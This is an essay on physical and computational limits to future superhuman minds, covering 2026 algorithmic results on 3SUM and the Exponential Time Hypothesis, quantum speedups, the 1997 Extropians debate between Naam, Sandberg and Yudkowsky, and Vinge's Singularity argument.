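The algorithm multiplies a table of N rows and D columns by one of D rows and N columns, where D is smaller than N and only some entries of the product are wanted. Calculating N²/√D wanted entries one at a time takes N²√D steps. Fast multiplication methods calculate all N² entries. The new algorithm starts from a fast method published in 1982, leaves out every operation that contributes only to unwanted entries, and takes about N²/D^0.063 steps. Researchers had already shown how to turn both 3SUM and shortest paths into problems of this type.

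The practical gain is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves less than 2 percent of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the work only on a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Later that month, *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* (Majdoddin, 2026) reduced the exponents to about 1.9945 and 2.9945, which shortened the list needed to halve the work to about 10⁵⁵ numbers, still too many for any machine on Earth.

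The third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999, concerned 3SAT, the version of the yes-or-no problem in the table above in which each condition involves at most three choices. It held that the time to solve 3SAT must grow as 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. OpenAI refuted it in late October, as did Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), each with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ choices. Unless some other method helped, the one-centimetre block would therefore still be limited to problems of roughly the same size as before.

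Most of the theory that rested on the old hypothesis also survives in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) returns to a 1990 conjecture by Stearns and Hunt, which allows the exponent to grow a little more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other fixed power below 1. The paper shows that many results still hold with slightly smaller exponents. For example, the old hypothesis implied that finding a round trip through every point of a flat network takes at least about 2^√n time. Stearns and Hunt's conjecture implies the same bound with √n replaced by n raised to any fixed power below one half.

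The way these assumptions failed matters more for predicting what a future mind could do than the size of the change. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from two years earlier on why people believed them. The main reason was that many people had looked for better algorithms and failed, which turned out to be weak evidence. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried a similar approach with other formulas, without success. By November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) had presented a different method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain and uses mostly elementary tricks. The paper also refuted the matching assumption for sets of five, seven or any larger odd number of integers.

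Such assumptions can also fail in groups. Researchers had linked dozens of problems by showing that a fast method for one would give a fast method for another. Because of these links, the new speedup carried over to many of the problems at once, though researchers had mostly taken the links as evidence that all the problems were hard.

*Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that proofs that depend on no assumption are now more valuable. Researchers can prove such results for restricted kinds of program, but the results may not apply to other kinds. For example, one proof shows that any shortest-path algorithm that only compares path lengths needs about n³ steps. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the new algorithm, which replaces the lengths with other numbers. Chipmakers similarly got past the diffraction limit without breaking the law of physics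 behind it.

Gasarch suggests assuming instead that 3SUM cannot be solved in fewer than about n^1.5 steps, at least until an AI finds a faster method. A much larger improvement may be possible, but there is no known reason to think it likely.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers could relax some software limits, but only for certain tasks. Markov points out that they are no faster than ordinary computers at sorting and some other tasks, and expects them to be useful only in niche applications.

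The most general quantum speedup is for searching. An ordinary computer may have to test all N possibilities one by one, while Grover's algorithm needs only about √N steps. One quantum computer taking ten billion steps a second could therefore search about as many possibilities in a year as the one-centimetre block of ordinary interlocks. The advantage shrinks when many machines share the work, because splitting a search among a million quantum computers makes it only a thousand times faster.

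Researchers have also assumed a limit for quantum computers. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) states a 2020 conjecture that, for problems like 3SAT with long enough conditions, they need at least roughly the square root of 2ⁿ steps. The October algorithms appear to refute this too, since a quantum computer can run any ordinary program and the new programs take fewer steps than that once n is large enough.

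How much all this would help a mind depends on what its thinking consists of. A mind that spent most of its time simulating chemistry might gain enormously from quantum hardware, while one that mostly sorted and retrieved memories might gain nothing.

### The Extropians list in 1997

In October 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list, who discussed radical future technology, argued over whether limits on greater-than-human minds could be known. Ramez Naam, then at Microsoft, opened the discussion with *Constraints on the "singularity"* (Naam, 1997). He asked where the growth of computing would level off under known physics, and suggested three constraints. Quantum mechanics limits how finely anyone can build. The speed of light limits how fast a mind can spread and how fast signals move within it. Finally, machines that assemble complex objects from molecules might be so sensitive to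 small errors that people could design them only by trial and error. Sandberg accepted the general idea but doubted the last constraint, because the designs by Drexler and Merkle look rigid rather than chaotic.

Yudkowsky rejected attempts to set physical limits on superhuman minds. He challenged anyone who wanted to set such a limit to set it on him first, and then offered ways around each one. Matter with negative mass would allow any amount of computing in a given volume without collapse into a black hole. Processes that use real numbers of unlimited precision might allow infinite computation. He also claimed that general relativity made the speed of light "fundamentally arbitrary".

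Sandberg answered that the challenge was useful only if the ways around the limits came from known physics or clearly marked extrapolations from it. Otherwise Yudkowsky could always win by invoking a "pink unicorn force". If negative matter could exist, empty space should decay into it. Quantum mechanics seems to rule out numbers of unlimited precision. The speed of light is the same everywhere locally. The solutions of general relativity that allow shortcuts through time don't resemble the observed universe.

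In reply, Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on anyone who asserts a limit. He argued that if known physics allows even one exception, the limit is practical rather than theoretical, a position he summed up as "One flaw, no law." His examples were the Casimir effect, in which the space between two metal plates has slightly negative energy, and Tipler cylinders, rotating bodies around which general relativity allows travel into the past.

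Yudkowsky was right that a single exception refutes a claim of strict impossibility, but his exceptions don't help anyone build a computer. With plates a nanometre apart, the textbook formula for the Casimir effect gives a negative mass of about five billionths of a kilogram per cubic metre. A cubic metre of diamond has a mass of about 3,500 kilograms, so the mass of the plates would far exceed the negative mass between them. Tipler's solution needs an infinitely long cylinder. When Sandberg asked which physical processes computers couldn't simulate, Yudkowsky could recall only something he had read in a book by Roger Penrose.

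Yudkowsky's standard is also the wrong one for making predictions. A limit that fails only in the presence of infinite cylinders is still a good guide to what anyone will build. Naam had acknowledged from the start that future minds might find ways past the limits, but complained that refusing to discuss the limits for that reason was "sticking your head in the sand". Naam wanted to know which gaps in current theory would be the first that technology ran into, so that researchers could work on those. That question makes sense even if every limit turns out to be temporary.

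One firm result came from the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information in any region of a given size and energy. Sandberg noted that computing power therefore cannot grow to infinity in a finite time, although some people had taken "singularity" to mean that it would. Sandberg also reasoned that if technology advanced at a steady rate, its growth would slow as gradually as it had sped up, with millennia of ever slower progress. But if each advance made the next one faster, growth would accelerate until it suddenly hit the physical limits.

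Known physics is incomplete, since nobody has a tested theory that covers both gravity and quantum mechanics. But that gap matters mostly at densities and energies far more extreme than those in anything made of molecules. It is a good reason to distrust estimates for black-hole computers, but it does little to suggest that rod logic could shed its heat more easily than thermodynamics allows.

### Vinge's argument

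Vinge had given a different reason for doubt four years earlier. Animals adapt to new problems only as fast as natural selection works. People can try things out in their heads, so they adapt thousands of times faster. Machines cleverer than people would be even faster, and would design still cleverer successors. Vinge concluded that existing ways of predicting the future would fail at that point, which he called the Singularity. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

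The argument is strongest for what such minds would invent and want. Anyone who could predict exactly which algorithm a cleverer mind would find would already have found it, and the events of October 2026 are a mild example. The argument is much weaker for physical limits, because we can estimate how much heat a surface can pass without knowing what the machine is computing. Vinge himself also made predictions about what would follow the Singularity. He expected plenty of uses for machines with roughly human abilities, and thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably consist of many parts, some of them very competent.

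A physical limit sets the most a builder could do, but builders may stop well short of it, depending on their aims. Sandberg expects beings that compete for resources to keep expanding until they reach the limits, and Vinge thought competition would make progress impossible to stop. Without competition, a builder might prefer a machine that was small, or cold and slow, or easy to repair. Henson and Hanson accepted most of the same figures for heat and delay but expected uploads to choose different speeds.

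### Possible at least and possible at most

Physical limits have an advantage over predictions of behaviour because they constrain intelligent beings, in Sandberg's words, "regardless of their motivations, culture or technology". No mind, however clever or motivated, could complete a thought involving all its parts in less time than light takes to cross it.

Lower bounds on what is possible are generally safer than upper bounds. One working design is enough to show that something is possible, but a proof that it is impossible has to cover every design anyone might ever think of, including those of minds much cleverer than the theorist. This is why Jordan's single counterexample was enough to show that energy alone doesn't cap the number of operations, and one algorithm was enough to overturn the assumption about 3SUM.

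A lower estimate can still be wrong if the design behind it doesn't work. Rod logic exists only on paper, so its speed is a less secure lower estimate than a transistor's. Even a sound lower estimate doesn't mean anyone will reach it soon. Industry forecasters once expected 10 GHz processors in the 45-nanometre generation, but according to Markov the real ones ran at 3 to 4 GHz.

The brain provides the most secure lower estimate for intelligence itself, since it supports a human mind in about 1.4 litres on 20 watts. Nobody has an upper estimate nearly as good, because it would have to cover every possible program as well as every possible machine.
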